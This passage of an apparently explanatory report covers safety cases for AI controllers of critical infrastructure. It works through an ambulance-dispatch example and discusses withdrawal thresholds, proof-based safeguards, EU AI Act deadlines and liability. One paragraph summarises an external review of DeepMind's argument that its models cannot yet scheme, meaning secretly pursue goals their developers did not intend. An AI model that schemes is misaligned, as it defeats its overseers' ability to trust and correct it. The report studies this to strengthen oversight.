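A result of 13 to 28 errors would neither support nor refute the second sub-claim. The city should then refuse a wider release, because it bears the burden of showing that the system is safe.

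The third sub-claim is the weakest. Without position data, dispatchers must radio the crews to find out who is nearest. If this takes five minutes, every life-threatening call involves a serious error. About 2.3 such calls arrive each hour, so a ten-hour outage would cause about 23 errors. A controller that makes a serious error on one in 800 of these calls would cause another 25 over the year, for a total of 48, which nearly uses up the allowance. If the outage came during a storm that tripled the number of calls, it would cause about 68 errors by itself.

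Wrong positions could be worse than missing ones, because the safety layer might approve a bad command and nobody would know to take over. A second source of positions, such as the crews' phones, would strengthen the safety case more than further work on the learned controller would.

### Inviting an attack on the argument

People outside the project should now try to find flaws in the argument. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater, including which parts of the argument it affects and whether it came from an expert, an incident or a software tool. One defeater can affect several parts. Faulty position data, for instance, undermines all three sub-claims in the ambulance case.

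*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is a rare published example of outside reviewers attacking a safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its AI models were not yet capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The company itself listed important defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the remaining risk while a defeater is unresolved. They also recommended that reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before reading the developer's opinion on this, so that it does not influence them.

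Some doubt always remains, and the reviewers allow it if someone has assessed the risk, communicated it and accepted it. In the ambulance case, the city could reasonably accept a small chance of a storm outage only after estimating how many patients it would affect.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

The safety case should specify in advance when the controller loses its authority, because a city that has already spent the money will be tempted to explain away bad results. One condition might be four serious errors in a week. A controller with a true serious-error rate of one in 800 would reach four by chance about once in 13 years. If the rate rose to one in 100, it would reach four in about half of all weeks, so the city would usually find out within two weeks.

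Other conditions need a faster response. If position data is out of date for more than 5% of vehicles for a minute, the controller should hand over automatically. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise advise industrial plant operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

### What retraining does to the argument

Retraining the AI module does not invalidate the proof of the safety layer, as long as the layer and its assumptions have not changed. A power-grid project funded by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, therefore plans to certify only the safety layer, so that engineers can replace the AI module without a new certificate.

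However, as with trains and taxis, the field data comes from the old version. If the city retrained the controller every month, no version would complete the five-month test. The city could retrain less often or reuse part of the evidence. Suppose the new version makes a different choice on 2% of 8,000 recorded calls. Experts can review those 160 calls individually without repeating the work for the rest. Even a few different choices can change where ambulances are later, so the new version should still start in one district.

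An update can also come from a supplier. A company whose agent uses a rented language model should have a contract that keeps the model version fixed, or at least requires the supplier to give notice of changes and time to repeat the tests.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which *The Nimrod Review* blamed for missing the danger. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

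In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, described how this happened. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the case to the manufacturers, and the engineers and crews at the aircraft's base had no part in it. Officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint session, although forty percent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. Military safety cases in general had become "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe rather than ask why it might be unsafe.

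Leveson has gone further, suggesting that safety cases can do harm even apart from their cost. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write the case only after finishing the design. But they accept that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs, is a credible concern.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable", but he recommends renaming them "risk cases" and changing how people write them. The case should be short, and the organisation that runs the system should write it, with front-line staff playing a major role. In the ambulance example, crews would know which tunnels block the radio signal, but a consultant might never find out.

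These remedies are sensible, but a team that writes its own case can still believe what it wants to. The city could also pay a second team to write the best argument against approval, and test reviewers by planting flaws in the case, much as operators can test human overseers. There is little evidence on how many accidents safety cases prevent, so measuring whether reviewers find real faults would be useful in itself.

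### AI with mathematical guarantees

Proofs offer a way around confirmation bias, since a computer can check them whatever the author hoped to find. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, that aims to extend them to much more complicated systems. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, set out the approach while directing the programme:

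1. Experts, with help from AI, describe the system and its safety requirements mathematically.
2. An AI produces a controller and a proof that it will meet those requirements.
3. A separate program checks the proof before anyone uses the controller.
4. During operation, monitors check that the real world still matches the mathematical description.

Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, which can be extremely hard. Engineers can therefore let an AI they do not trust search for proofs, as long as they trust the small program that checks them.

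The main objection is that a proof holds only for the system described. Dalrymple accepts this and includes the fourth step for that reason. But monitors can detect only the departures that someone has chosen to measure, and the requirements may also be wrong. Dalrymple suggests that AI might help prevent blackouts like the Iberian one, and his example of a requirement is that voltage must never drop below a certain level. But overvoltage caused that blackout, so a controller proved to meet only that requirement could have allowed the same failure.

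A good reply is that written requirements are easier to inspect than a neural network. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 update to the programme's plan, recognises that trust will increasingly rest on the requirements and assumptions. The programme is funding tools to help people examine them.

The programme has so far not put a proved learned controller in charge of public infrastructure. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI, because general AI models were improving faster than expected (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It moved £18 million into proof tools and made cybersecurity its first application area. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections such as those between parts of a power grid. Ammann reports that international agreement on requiring such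 proofs for powerful AI has become less likely.

In HACMS, an earlier American military programme, proved software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. This gives some reason for optimism, but the components were conventional software rather than learned controllers. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which ARIA funds, is working on learned control of small devices connected to the grid. According to the project, the lack of safety guarantees has kept such methods out of industry. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027. Until it produces a working example, proof is more useful for the ambulance system's small safety layer than for its learned controller.

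### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act places its strictest general duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards were late.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
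| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The infrastructure list covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. AI can count as a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger people or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the second criterion can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

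Under the July regulation, software intended only to improve performance or efficiency has no safety function. But the regulation keeps the second route, so a company cannot safely assume that calling its grid controller an "efficiency tool" exempts the controller from the rules. The company should first work out what happens when the controller fails.

The ambulance controller's classification does not depend on this definition, because Annex III lists emergency dispatch separately (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, 2026). If the city's public ambulance service introduces the controller before December 2027, it may have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A significant design change after December 2027 would make the duties apply sooner.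 Private operators of older systems have no such final deadline, so they have a reason to keep an old design even when a change would make it safer.

For most Annex III uses, including infrastructure and emergency dispatch, the provider assesses its own compliance, so an operator that wants an independent challenge to the safety argument will usually have to arrange one. Aircraft, trains and cars mostly fall under their own safety laws, which will include similar requirements. EASA's learning assurance is part of the work to add them.

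### The joint government principles

The guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies applies across industries but is not binding. Besides warning about language models, the agencies advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. They also recommend testing AI away from live equipment, keeping a way to bypass or replace it, and limiting its active control when no person is involved.

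The fastest tasks leave too little time for the last of these, so the operator has to rely on a safety layer instead of a person. The agencies also note that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards of industrial plant. Following the principles is therefore useful evidence of good management but does not replace a safety case.

### Who is liable when no person decided

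Suppose the ambulance controller sends a distant crew and the patient dies. No dispatcher chose that crew, but someone may still be liable.

The ambulance service can be liable for negligence. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a case about an unexplained delay, England's Court of Appeal held that an ambulance service owed a duty of care to a patient whose call it had accepted. If the dispatcher were automatic, a court would probably examine earlier human decisions, such as whether the service had tested the system properly and kept enough staff for the fallback.

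Under a new EU directive on product liability, 2024/2853, a manufacturer can be liable if its product was defective, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer can remain liable for defects caused by updates under its control. If technical complexity makes a likely defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it. The directive covers death, injury and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses, such as those of a business whose staff arrive late because a train controller failed.

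Liability is harder to assign when the harm comes from an unsafe interaction. If the hospital's queue reports and the ambulance controller each worked as designed, both suppliers may deny that their product was defective. The directive requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the product, which should help. A contract that makes one organisation responsible for the combined system would help more, and the parties should sign it before the system is put into use.

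The safety case may become evidence in court. An unaddressed hazard recorded in it would show that the operator knew about the danger, so lawyers may advise engineers to write less down. Regulators can counter this by treating a missing hazard analysis as a serious failure in its own right, so that omitting a known danger is riskier for the operator than recording it.
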